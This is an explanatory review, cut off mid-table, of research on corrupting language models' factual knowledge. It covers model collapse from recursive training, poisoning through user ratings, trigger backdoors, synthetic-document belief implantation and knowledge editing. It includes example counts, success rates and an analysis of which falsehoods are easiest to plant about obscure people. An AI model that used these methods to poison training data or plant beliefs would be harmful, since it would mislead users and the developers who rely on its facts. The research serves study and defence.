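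One mathematical example uses a bell curve. A program estimates the average and spread of some numbers, draws new numbers from the resulting curve, and repeats this using only the new ones. The spread shrinks toward zero while the average drifts from its true value. For bell curves, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* finds that the spread vanishes after roughly as many rounds as there are numbers in each sample. If the numbers were guesses at a birth year, they would end up close together and probably wrong, even though no one chose a false year.

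Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a very small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, its error in predicting real text rose at first, then fell and leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Later generations mostly produced text that the first model would have found likely, but they also began to produce some that it would never have written. Shumailov and colleagues describe these later generations as "misperceiving reality based on errors introduced by their ancestors". Of the research on model collapse, this experiment is the closest to the technique, although the researchers measured how well the models predicted text and didn't check particular facts.

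Researchers don't agree on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in average error to the loss of all variety. Two of them describe what could happen to Halloran. Rare content could disappear, which would remove 1841, and content that the real data never contained could appear, which would add 1852.

A model can lose facts well before its writing deteriorates. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations of that text. After each round they asked it 500 questions in five subjects, such as geography and world religions. The model was accurate at first, but then its answers became increasingly wrong while remaining well formed. When all the training text was synthetic, it finally became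 incoherent. With 25 percent synthetic text, the well-formed but wrong answers came only in later rounds.

The decline also depended on how the question was asked. In one test on American history, where half the training text was synthetic, the model's accuracy fell to chance by the sixth round when the prompt included worked examples. When the prompt asked for a short answer, accuracy stayed above chance until about the eighth round. Someone who checks the model with only one kind of prompt could therefore misjudge the extent of the damage.

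Keisha and colleagues also trained the model on a set of texts about religion and its own continuations of them. Its accuracy on questions about religion fell by only about 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.8 points after training on general text. Training a model on its own unselected output about a subject doesn't necessarily do much damage to its knowledge of that subject, which is another reason to think that selection is the more dangerous part of the technique. The evidence is limited because this was a workshop paper on one small model, and its questions covered school-level knowledge rather than long-tail facts.

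Averages over many questions can hide an uneven decline. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) finds that repeated training on synthetic instructions and answers can strengthen a model's strong skills while weakening its weak ones. If the pattern also holds for facts, the model would recall famous people's birth years more reliably and Halloran's less reliably.

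### Does keeping real data prevent it?

The first studies to warn of model collapse assumed that new synthetic data replaces all earlier data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding new synthetic data to the existing data. Performance got steadily worse with replacement, but accumulation avoided the collapse. Accumulation is closer to reality, because earlier data stays on the internet after a model is trained.

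The reason is easiest to see in simple linear models, where the error can be calculated exactly. With replacement, each round adds as much error as the first, so after ten rounds the error is ten times as large. With accumulation, the batch added in the tenth round is only a tenth of the total, and its noise contributes just a hundredth as much. The total error, as a multiple of the error in the first round, is then

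1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The error stays below 1.64 times its starting value however long the loop runs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider group of statistical models. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about individual runs instead of averages over many. The simple models he studied collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays.

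These results assume that the errors in each batch of synthetic data arise only by chance, and that nobody has biased them in a particular direction.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, drop that assumption. They count as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, and they let the difference persist however much data there is. When synthetic data makes up a fixed share of a very large training set, they find that it adds an error of roughly

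(synthetic share)² × mismatch,

where the mismatch measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. More data doesn't reduce this error as long as the share stays the same. They therefore conclude that even 1 percent synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model.

A program could estimate Halloran's birth year by averaging its sources. If half the sources give 1841 and half give 1852, the estimate is 1846.5. The squared error is about 30, compared with 121 if every source were false. Adding a million more sources in the same proportions would not change the estimate. If only 1 percent of the sources were false, the squared error would also persist as sources were added, but it would be about 0.01. "As little as 1%" describes when the harm begins, and the harm at that level can be very small.

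The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulates, but errors in the same direction don't. Selecting false answers for training produces errors in the same direction, so Dohmatob and colleagues' assumption fits the technique better than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' does. The relevant share of false text may also be much larger than 1 percent. A single false biography is a negligible part of the web, but if only one other page gives Halloran's birth year, the false biography is half of the available evidence on it.

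Both sides rely mainly on regression, the fitting of numerical relationships, which is very different from a language model storing birth years. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on synthetic children's stories. The results supported their theory, but the stories involved no facts about real people. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, used a simple statistical language model and reached a middle position. In their model, collapse is certain when all the data is synthetic, but it can be avoided when some of the data is real and the amount of synthetic data stays below a certain limit.

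Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the studies by how realistic their conditions are. They predict that average error won't rise catastrophically but that some rare content will disappear, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. (Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers aren't independent.) The team also notes that existing proofs of the benefits of keeping real data cover only average error. Suppose questions about obscure people make up 1 percent of a test, and a model's accuracy on them falls from 50 percent to zero. Its overall score drops by half a percentage point, which a developer could easily miss or attribute to chance.

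In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three models repeatedly read posts from a shared collection, wrote one-sentence predictions about Bitcoin, and added them to the collection. After 60 rounds, the three models gave nearly identical answers. The 20 original posts by people stayed in the collection throughout, but made up only about a tenth of it by the end. The models read the posts through retrieval and were never retrained, so the experiment shows a loss of variety in their answers but doesn't show that their stored knowledge would change in the same way.

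*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines what happens when many models learn from one another. It represents models and data sources as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one learns from another's output. A model that learns only from itself collapses because it has no connection to a stable source such as human writing. A second model that keeps learning from both a stable source and the collapsing model, with equal weight on each, also collapses despite its access to real data.

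This result could apply to an open-weight model that someone has retrained on its own inventions, since its output might reach models whose developers also use plenty of human text. But Wu and colleagues assume that the bad source supplies data in every round, that nobody filters it out, and that all the models are meant to learn the same truth. Their proofs cover regression and related statistical methods, and their experiments with real data used images. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on whether language models collapse, and how severely, as fragmented. They are building shared tools for researchers to run and compare full retraining loops.

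## Which experiments come closest to the full technique?

Hillel and colleagues came closest to the full technique by training a model on its own false statements. The attack worked well when the model had to choose between two answers, but mostly failed when it had to write its own answer. Other experiments have planted falsehoods much more firmly, using text the model hadn't produced.

### Rating false statements up

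Some companies periodically train their models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Hillel and colleagues asked whether a single ordinary user could teach a model a falsehood through these ratings.

Their main falsehood was about the "wag", an invented animal that supposedly lives in the African jungle. They prompted the model to sometimes describe wags as real and sometimes give a harmless answer, and they upvoted the false descriptions. The prompts had to produce both kinds of answer because a user can't reward a falsehood the model never states, and training can hardly make it more likely if the model always states it.

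Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. The usual training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked the model about wags without the special prompts. In one test it chose between a true and a false statement, and in the other it answered an open question and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the falsehood.

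For comparison, the researchers also put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data. An ordinary chatbot user couldn't do that, but anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model could.

| How the falsehood entered training | Chose the false statement | Stated it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (original model) | 5% | not reported |
| User ratings | 51% | no effect at ordinary volumes |
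| User ratings, prompts closer to the test question | 65% | no effect at ordinary volumes, 16% in a much larger run |
| User ratings, second training method | 11% | 5% |
| Direct insertion | 97% | 93% |

A developer who relied on a short test of general knowledge would not have noticed anything wrong, because the model's score barely changed. It went from 63.2 to 62.9 percent after direct insertion and stayed around 60 percent after training on user ratings.

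A model that picked at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time, so the 51 percent figure means that the first version of the attack left the model, on average, at about chance on wags. That might disappoint someone trying to plant a particular lie, but it would be a success for someone who only wants the model to be unreliable, since the original model had rejected the false statement 95 percent of the time.

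The rate was higher for false financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500 in one day. The model chose the false statement about 81 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. The starting rate was high because small models often guess on questions like these. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73 percent. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the falsehood because it is mostly about other things. This would be a particular problem for obscure facts, since hardly anyone else is likely to be rating answers about Halloran.

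### Where the effect disappeared

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10 to 40 percent of them poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples, the most in that range, the model's answers to open questions about the invented animals and the news stories changed little. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16 percent of answers.

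Hillel and colleagues suggest that enough poisoned examples would eventually overcome the model's earlier training. But in their own comparison, direct insertion achieved 93 percent with about 200 poisoned examples, while user ratings achieved 16 percent with 5,000, so volume seems to be only part of the explanation. The more likely obstacle is that the model learned the falsehood in reply to contrived prompts and didn't carry it over to plain questions.

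That obstacle may matter less for Halloran, because the model already sometimes answers 1852 when asked a plain question about his birth year. Training on that question and answer would resemble the direct-insertion run in form, but the falsehood would come from the model itself, as in the user-ratings run. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so the 93 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

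The study's third falsehood, a bad programming habit, supports the same conclusion. The researchers upvoted code that skipped a standard security check, and the flaw then appeared in 60 percent of open answers with the usual 200 poisoned examples. They think it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to replace what it knows with a new concept. If they're right, 1852 may be more like the insecure code than the wag.

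There is little evidence that the attack works under different training methods. The main method trains on single ratings, while the second trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. For the second method, the paper reports 11 percent for choosing the false statement and 5 percent for open answers, and calls these effects "comparable" to the earlier ones. It is unclear whether 11 percent is the final rate or the increase, but either way the effect is far smaller than 51 or 65 percent.

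It is also unclear how fully the experiment reproduced a real exchange with users. According to the main text, the model generated every response, but the appendix describes a program that assembled training examples from a prepared bank of statements and assigned the ratings automatically. The difference may be small, since the prompts asked the model to repeat one of two supplied sentences. But in a separate check, Zephyr repeated the false sentence word for word in only 68 percent of its responses and sometimes added text, so records of real exchanges would have been messier.

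The factual part of the study covered only two invented animals and four news stories. Six subjects are too few to show how results vary between them, and none resembles the birth year of a real but little-known person.

### Falsehoods prepared in advance

Fine-tuning on purpose-written examples can make a model state a falsehood reliably. In *AutoBackdoor*, 100 poisoned examples mixed into 1,000 ordinary ones taught three small models the false claim that McDonald's is an AI company. When a prompt contained the trigger, the claim appeared in 95 percent of tests on a Llama model, 100 percent on a Mistral model and 44 percent on a Qwen model. With only ten poisoned examples, the rate was 61 percent on the Mistral model and 13 percent on the Qwen model.

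These models differed even though they all have seven or eight billion parameters, so results from any one of them, including Zephyr, may not hold for others. The test also measured only whether the trigger produced the claim, not whether a model had come to treat McDonald's as an AI company in its other answers.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied implanted beliefs, where "belief" means only that a model behaves as though a statement were true. They wanted to know whether a model trained on a false fact merely repeats it or also uses and defends it. Their purpose was protective, because controlling what a model treats as true could help researchers test it for dangerous behavior.

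They used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all assume the false fact is true, and another model trains on them. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model about ten times the size of Zephyr. The facts fell into four groups:

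- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- conceivable but false earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022
- technical errors that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- obvious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

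One model learned the false claim that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking it about baking temperatures, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on this and other falsehoods generally used them in tasks like these, but less so when the errors were obvious.

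Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles only slightly reduced their belief in the plausible falsehoods. The beliefs also mostly survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. When the researchers put a falsehood in the prompt of a model that hadn't been trained on it, the model used it readily but often abandoned it when challenged.

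Asking Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to think for longer also had a negligible effect on six implanted facts. At one point the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but still gave 450°F.

The obvious errors were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text stating it. Such a model may count as believing the law on one question but not on another, so a single test can overstate or understate the effect of training.

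Slocum and colleagues also put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained a probe, a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five false earlier events, classifying them as true.

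### Why plausibility matters for hallucinations

How firmly training implanted a false fact depended strongly on the probability the model gave it beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures of success, it accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of a fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

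If the pattern holds for obscure facts, a model's own hallucinations should be relatively easy to implant. This is probably the best indirect evidence that the technique could work on individual facts, but it is an inference from 24 facts that researchers selected, none of which began as the model's own guess.

Some of the work's other findings are less favorable to the technique. The false facts typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to take hold, and documents that contradicted one another worked less well. Unselected hallucinations, such as a model's varying guesses about Halloran, constantly contradict one another. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, made-up ones or none, which should worry developers who hope that models will learn to discount doubtful sources on their own.

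Depth of belief may also matter less for Halloran than for cakes. Oven temperature affects cooking times, equipment and safety rules, so a model with a shallow false belief about it will eventually contradict itself. Little else depends on a surveyor's birth year, so a model could mislead a reader about it without holding the error very deeply.

### Thousands of falsehoods in one model

Implanting one fact at a time is too slow a way to make a model unreliable about a whole area. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained single models on documents covering as many as 10,000 false facts. But their aim was a model that would accept any false fact stated in a special part of its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't need to retrain it for each one.

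The test used false facts that the model had never seen in training. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The model had learned to go along with false facts supplied in a prompt, whatever the fact. When challenged directly, it held to them less firmly than models trained on a single fact did.

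The experiment shows that training on thousands of falsehoods can leave a model working normally, with about the same scores on three standard tests as before. It doesn't show that a model can store thousands of falsehoods and repeat them when they aren't in the prompt, which the technique would need. In early trials, more aggressive training did make the model assert false facts that weren't in the prompt, which hints that storing many at once is possible. The researchers deliberately chose a gentler setting to avoid this.

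A side result bears more directly on general unreliability. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models given ordinary training on a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart, though their scores on the standard tests held steady. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability. If one false fact can have this effect, the technique might also make a model less reliable about people its training examples never mention. But the effect could be specific to this kind of document, and nobody has measured it after training on a model's own guesses.

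### What nobody has tried

None of these studies trained a model to give wrong answers about a large number of real but obscure people. The amount of text required could be a serious obstacle. At the rate Slocum and colleagues found, implanting one false fact about each of 1,000 people would take 2 to 10 million documents, or 1 to 5 billion tokens, and the upper end is nearly as much text as all of Wikipedia. Long-tail facts might need far less, since the model has little stored knowledge to overcome. A large set of similar falsehoods might also damage untargeted neighboring facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, for example, training on a made-up city damaged the model's knowledge of Milan. However, *Deep Ignorance* attempted something on the scale of a whole subject and failed.

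None of the studies repeated the cycle by collecting new errors from the altered model and training on them. A falsehood might grow stronger with each round, as repeated selection would suggest, or it might fade as the developer added ordinary data. Each experiment measured the model soon after its poisoned training, so both possibilities remain open. The experiments provide even less evidence about whether a later model trained on the altered model's output would inherit the error.

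The largest open question may be how current models would respond. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones, within the range they tested. Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, suspect that more capable models could be harder to mislead because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at detecting conflicts with it. That protection would be weakest for someone like Halloran, because even a very large model has little information about Halloran that could contradict a false year.

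Hillel and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 would produce the false statements when prompted, which it did 43 percent of the time, but they didn't train it on those statements. *AutoBackdoor* fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, on 200 poisoned examples through OpenAI's service. The model then recommended a chosen brand in nearly every triggered test. So a large commercial model can learn a planted answer from a small amount of data, at least when the answer is a brand recommendation and someone has direct access to the model's fine-tuning.

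## Are obscure facts easier to corrupt than well-known ones?

A language model probably loses obscure facts more easily than famous ones, although it may then make less use of the false claims that replace them. The two most relevant studies seem to contradict each other, largely because one counts every wrong answer as damage, while the other counts only the wrong answer that the researchers planted.

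### One altered detail

Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They chose ten pairs of topics, each with a famous and an obscure member of the same field, and judged fame by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. For example, they paired the chip maker Nvidia with the much less well-known Lattice Semiconductor. They then took accurate articles about each topic and changed a single date, place or name. In Nvidia's case, they changed the founding year from 1993 to 1990 and repeated the error in every version of the text. They call these texts "poison pills".

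They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on question-and-answer versions of the texts and asked it about the altered detail many times. Their measure of damage was

error rate after training − error rate before training.

With 200 poisoned examples, the error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points on famous topics and 53.6 points on obscure ones. According to the paper's abstract, the damage to obscure topics was 54.6 percent greater, but these figures give about 53.6 percent (the match with the 53.6 points is a coincidence). Causing the same damage took about 40 percent fewer examples on an obscure topic than on a famous one.

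The gap remained when the researchers mixed each poisoned example with 49 or 99 ordinary ones from Wikipedia, but the damage was smaller. Hillel and colleagues found a similar result with user ratings.

Subtracting the earlier error rate may understate the difference between famous and obscure topics. If the model had originally answered 10 percent of questions about famous topics and 30 percent of questions about obscure ones incorrectly, then training would have made it get wrong about 39 percent of the famous-topic questions it used to get right, and 77 percent of the obscure ones.

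This measure doesn't work for the most obscure facts. If a model never gets Halloran's birth year right, training it to say 1852 every time wouldn't raise its error rate. Lattice Semiconductor is obscure only compared with Nvidia, and it has its own Wikipedia page. The experiment therefore covers facts that a model has learned, but only weakly, rather than facts that appear on just one or two web pages. Ten pairs of topics is also a small sample.

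People also found the errors harder to notice when the topic was obscure. Peng and colleagues asked 200 people to tell authentic facts from altered ones, and the participants were right only 44 percent of the time. Their accuracy was about 20 percent higher on famous topics than on obscure ones.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Peng and colleagues explain the effect of poison pills with a simple model of memory. It treats one layer of a language model as a grid of numbers that turns an internal pattern standing for a question, k, into another pattern standing for the answer. Training on a false answer changes the layer's output for that question by

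step size × |k|² × (false answer − current answer).

If every example gives the same false answer, the changes to the model all point in the same direction and add up. Unrelated errors produce changes in different directions, which the researchers argue average out to roughly zero.

Suppose the stored answer were a single number, 1841, and each example moved it 1 percent of the way toward the year in that example. A hundred examples giving 1852 would move it to about 1848. If the examples alternated between 1830 and 1852, it would stay close to 1841. But if the wrong years were 1846, 1852 and 1860, it would drift upward, because all three are later than 1841. Varied errors cancel out only if they balance around the current answer.

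Training a model on all of its own guesses, without selecting among them, changes nothing on average because the guesses balance in this way. Errors made up by someone else don't necessarily balance.

Scattered errors can also make a model less reliable even when no single error replaces the correct answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes very small models trained on half correct and half false examples. When all the false examples followed one rule, the models preferred the correct answer to the false one 47 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This rose to 79 percent with two competing false rules and 83 percent with three. But the correct answer's share of the total probability didn't rise. It was 48 percent with one or two false rules and 42 percent with three, although this measure tends to read low in models this small.

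Both results can be true at once. If the correct answer has a probability of one half and three false answers have one sixth each, the correct answer is three times as likely as any false one, but an answer sampled from the model is still wrong half the time. Scattered errors are therefore a poor way to make a model repeat one specific falsehood, but they could still help someone who only wants to make it unreliable. A model that always gave its most likely answer would be safer.

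Peng and colleagues also tested their idea directly by comparing poison pills with two other kinds of false text. One imitated natural hallucinations by changing several details at random. The other kept the targeted error but added random changes around it. The comparison used 200 poisoned examples, with 99 ordinary examples for each poisoned one.

| Poison pills compared with | Extra damage, famous topics | Extra damage, obscure topics |
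|---|---|---|
| Imitated hallucinations | 32.8% | 65.4% |
| Targeted error with random changes | 25.4% | 53.3% |

On obscure topics, the imitated hallucinations did about 60 percent as much damage as the poison pills. This is evidence against the simplest form of the technique, training a model on whatever it makes up. It also agrees with the calculations for repeated training, where selecting the answers mattered much more than repeating the cycle.

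But 60 percent is still a lot of damage, and the difference was smaller without the ordinary text, when the poison pills needed only about 14 percent fewer examples than the imitated hallucinations to do the same harm. The imitations may also have been more scattered than real hallucinations. A model asked about Halloran might keep giving the same few plausible years, while random alterations don't tend to repeat. If the test questions covered only one detail per topic, they would also have missed any damage that the imitations did to the other details.

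### Spare copies and neighboring topics

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for why facts about famous topics are harder to corrupt. The first is that a famous fact appears so often in training that the model may store it in several places, so damage to one copy leaves the others intact. The second is that famous topics have more associations, which may help the model find the right answer when part of its memory is damaged. Nvidia, for example, is linked to graphics cards, gaming and AI, while Lattice Semiconductor has fewer such links.

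If spare copies protect a fact, larger models should be more robust, because they have more room for copies. The researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters to versions with 70 or 72 billion. With 200 poisoned examples, the damage was 37.2 percent greater in the small models than in the large ones on famous topics, and 63.6 percent greater on obscure ones.

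They also tested compressed models, which developers make by cutting parameters out of a finished model or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Compression should remove spare copies of facts. The compressed models suffered 17.6 percent more damage than the originals on famous topics and 25.5 percent more on obscure ones. However, each compressed model was smaller than its original (8 billion parameters instead of 15 billion in one case), so this comparison partly repeats the size test.

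Redundancy doesn't easily explain why the effect is larger on obscure topics. If obscure facts have few spare copies, removing copies should hurt famous facts more. Perhaps losing one of two copies matters more than losing one of ten. A simpler possibility is that large models know obscure facts better to begin with. Peng and colleagues didn't count copies, and they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show that redundancy and association are enough to explain the difference.

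The evidence for association comes from neighboring topics. False text about a famous topic did 26.1 percent more damage when the researchers combined it with false text about a famous neighbor, such as Nvidia's rival AMD. Obscure topics showed no such effect. In eight of ten cases, the famous topic also resembled its famous neighbor more than the obscure topic did, judging by which words the model gave weight to as it processed each topic.

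Damage also spread between famous topics. In one test, false text that targeted only Nvidia raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points and errors about AMD by about 15. When the target was an obscure topic, errors about it rose by about 65 points, but errors about its neighbors rose by less than 7.5.

The links that help a model recall a famous fact therefore also seem to spread damage, while an obscure fact is easier to corrupt but has fewer links. To make a model unreliable about minor historical figures in general, someone would apparently have to corrupt them one at a time. At 200 examples per person, a thousand surveyors would take 200,000 examples. That is far less text than the work of Slocum and colleagues implied, but it would still cover only those thousand people, and results for single topics may not hold when one model is trained on all of them.

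Harm can sometimes spread further, as it did from the made-up city of Bergadena to Milan. But that damage depended on a resemblance between names, which may work differently from a connection between topics. Training could also make a model more likely to guess about people it doesn't know, as Kang and colleagues found with unfamiliar trivia. Counting errors about a few neighboring companies wouldn't reveal that change.

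### Where common falsehoods took hold more easily

Researchers developed knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, to correct errors with little compute. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to plant falsehoods in five open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They reached the opposite conclusion about whether obscure facts are easier to corrupt.

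Some of their falsehoods concerned common knowledge, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others used specialist terms, such as the claim that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination (the process that insulates nerve fibers). The researchers tried three methods: rewriting the parameters where a model seems to store the fact, fine-tuning a single layer, and stating the falsehood in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged.

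They then asked three kinds of question. After the edit about vaccines, they asked a direct question about what vaccines contain, a reworded version of it, and a related question about "immunizations". An answer counted as a success only if it matched the planted falsehood. The table gives averages across the five models, calculated from the published results, with common falsehoods before the slash and specialist ones after it.

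| Method | Direct question | Reworded question | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a stored fact | 74% / 65% | 49% / 48% | 50% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 60% / 51% | 45% / 37% | 49% / 32% |
| Stating it in the prompt | 92% / 89% | 77% / 83% | 85% / 53% |

Specialist falsehoods were harder to plant on average, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but most of the difference comes from the related questions. Common falsehoods did better on those in all 15 combinations of model and method, while specialist falsehoods did better on direct questions in six of the 15.

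The bottom row suggests why. When the falsehood is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to store anything, yet the gap on related questions is still 32 points. So that gap can't come only from how firmly an edit is stored in the parameters. More likely, the models could equate vaccines with immunizations but couldn't make similar connections between specialist terms.

Even on direct questions, common falsehoods averaged about 7 points higher than specialist ones. Much of this gap came from one model, Llama 3 8B. Without it, the averages were 73 percent for common falsehoods and 70 percent for specialist ones.

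### Whether both results can be right

The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because Chen and colleagues found the clearest advantage for common falsehoods in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model Peng and colleagues used for their main comparison. The models' answers before editing don't explain it either. They gave the planted answers to at most 5 percent of the direct questions, so subtracting those cases hardly changes the comparison.

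Differences in method may explain a little of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues trained on up to 250 texts that repeated one error and adjusted many layers of the model, whereas Chen and colleagues made one edit at a time. But fine-tuning one layer, the most similar of Chen's three methods to a poison pill, still worked better for common falsehoods than for obscure ones in four of the five models.

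How each team measured success probably matters more. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions about a fact correctly before training. Afterward, it might give the right answer 30 times, the planted falsehood 30 times and some other wrong answer 40 times. Errors have risen by 50 points, but the attack produced the planted falsehood only 30 percent of the time. If training tends to produce this mix of answers for obscure facts, they will look fragile in a study that counts all errors and resistant in one that counts only the planted falsehood.

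The two teams also defined obscurity differently. Peng and colleagues went by searches and page views, while Chen and colleagues went by specialist vocabulary, though osteoblasts are not a rare subject in medical writing. Microchips in vaccines are a famous conspiracy theory, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Slocum and colleagues found that a falsehood is easier to implant when the model already assigns it a high probability. An advantage for common falsehoods may therefore partly reflect how familiar the falsehood is, and the fame of the true fact may matter less.

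Two other studies of knowledge editing help separate these effects. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured popularity in several ways, including Wikipedia page views and the number of links a subject has in a database of facts. Edits to popular facts worked nearly as well as other edits on direct questions, but much worse on reworded ones. With the method that rewrites a stored fact, success was about 14 points below average for the most viewed subjects and about 21 points below for the most connected ones.

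The team also had GPT-4 hold conversations with Llama 2 7B about 50 facts that they had successfully replaced. In 38 percent of the conversations, the edited model went back to the original answer at some point. One edit made the model name the biologist Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, a Stephen King novel, but the model contradicted itself when the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession. Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses the original memory without erasing it, and they suggest that weakly remembered facts may be easier to edit. Halloran's birth year is such a fact, since a model has almost no original memory of it to go back to.

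Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, tested whether a fact's rarity makes its replacement harder to learn. They edited true medical facts into models and grouped the facts by how many documents in PubMed, a database of medical research, mentioned both parts of the fact. With the most effective method, rarity made almost no difference when models were asked directly. They repeated 98.0 percent of the rarest facts and 98.7 percent of the most common ones. Rarity made a small difference on reworded questions, where the figures were 68.4 and 72.5 percent.

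The difference was larger on a separate set of test questions, where accuracy on the rarest facts was 16 percent lower, in relative terms, than on the most common ones. Yi and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions with several right answers, which made up 90.4 percent of the rarest group. For example, high blood pressure is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease, so a model can name one of them correctly and still not match the expected answer. This problem wouldn't affect a question about Halloran's birth year, which has only one right answer.

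The studies suggest that a model loses the right answer more easily when a fact is rare, but also has more trouble applying a new claim about that fact elsewhere, much as Hillel and colleagues found with their invented animal. The result from Peng and colleagues is therefore more relevant to someone who only wants a model to be wrong about minor figures, since losing the right answer is enough, while the result from Chen and colleagues is more relevant to someone who wants a model to reason from a particular lie about an obscure subject. Neither team used errors that a model had produced unprompted, and none of these studies settles what happens to facts that a model never learned.

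### Whether larger models resist better

Findings on model size also conflict. Peng and colleagues found larger models more robust, but they compared only a few pairs of models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data that was up to 2 percent poisoned. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behavior faster. After five passes over the data, the relationship with size was statistically significant for two of the three behaviors tested and pointed in the same direction for the third. Gemma 2 was the only family that seemed to show the opposite trend.

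Both teams tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement. They also used a similar kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But Bowen and colleagues measured how quickly a model learned a new behavior, such as a political slant, while Peng and colleagues measured how easily it lost a fact. A large model could be better both at learning new patterns from a few examples and at keeping what it already knows.

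Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs went at least as deep in larger models, which gives some support to this reading. If it is right, size protects a fact only when the larger model has learned it well. A model with 70 billion parameters may have learned firmly when Lattice Semiconductor was founded, while one with 8 billion has learned it only weakly. That would explain why size made the most difference on the obscure topics in the poison-pill study. Neither model would already have learned a year for Halloran, and the larger one might learn the false year from fewer examples, though nobody seems to have tested this.

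## How does false text reach models in use, and who has tried to plant it?

Halloran's false birth year does no harm until a model that people use has learned it. In the experiments described so far, the researchers trained the models themselves, but outsiders have to rely on other people. They can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model, put text on the web in the hope that developers collect it for pretraining, or count on developers to train new models on a corrupted model's output. Hillel and colleagues tested another route, user ratings.

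A model can also repeat the same wrong year after retrieving it from a web page, but retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the error usually disappears when the page does. When a chatbot repeats propaganda, it therefore matters whether it learned the claim in training or looked it up.

| Route | Who could get the false year | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
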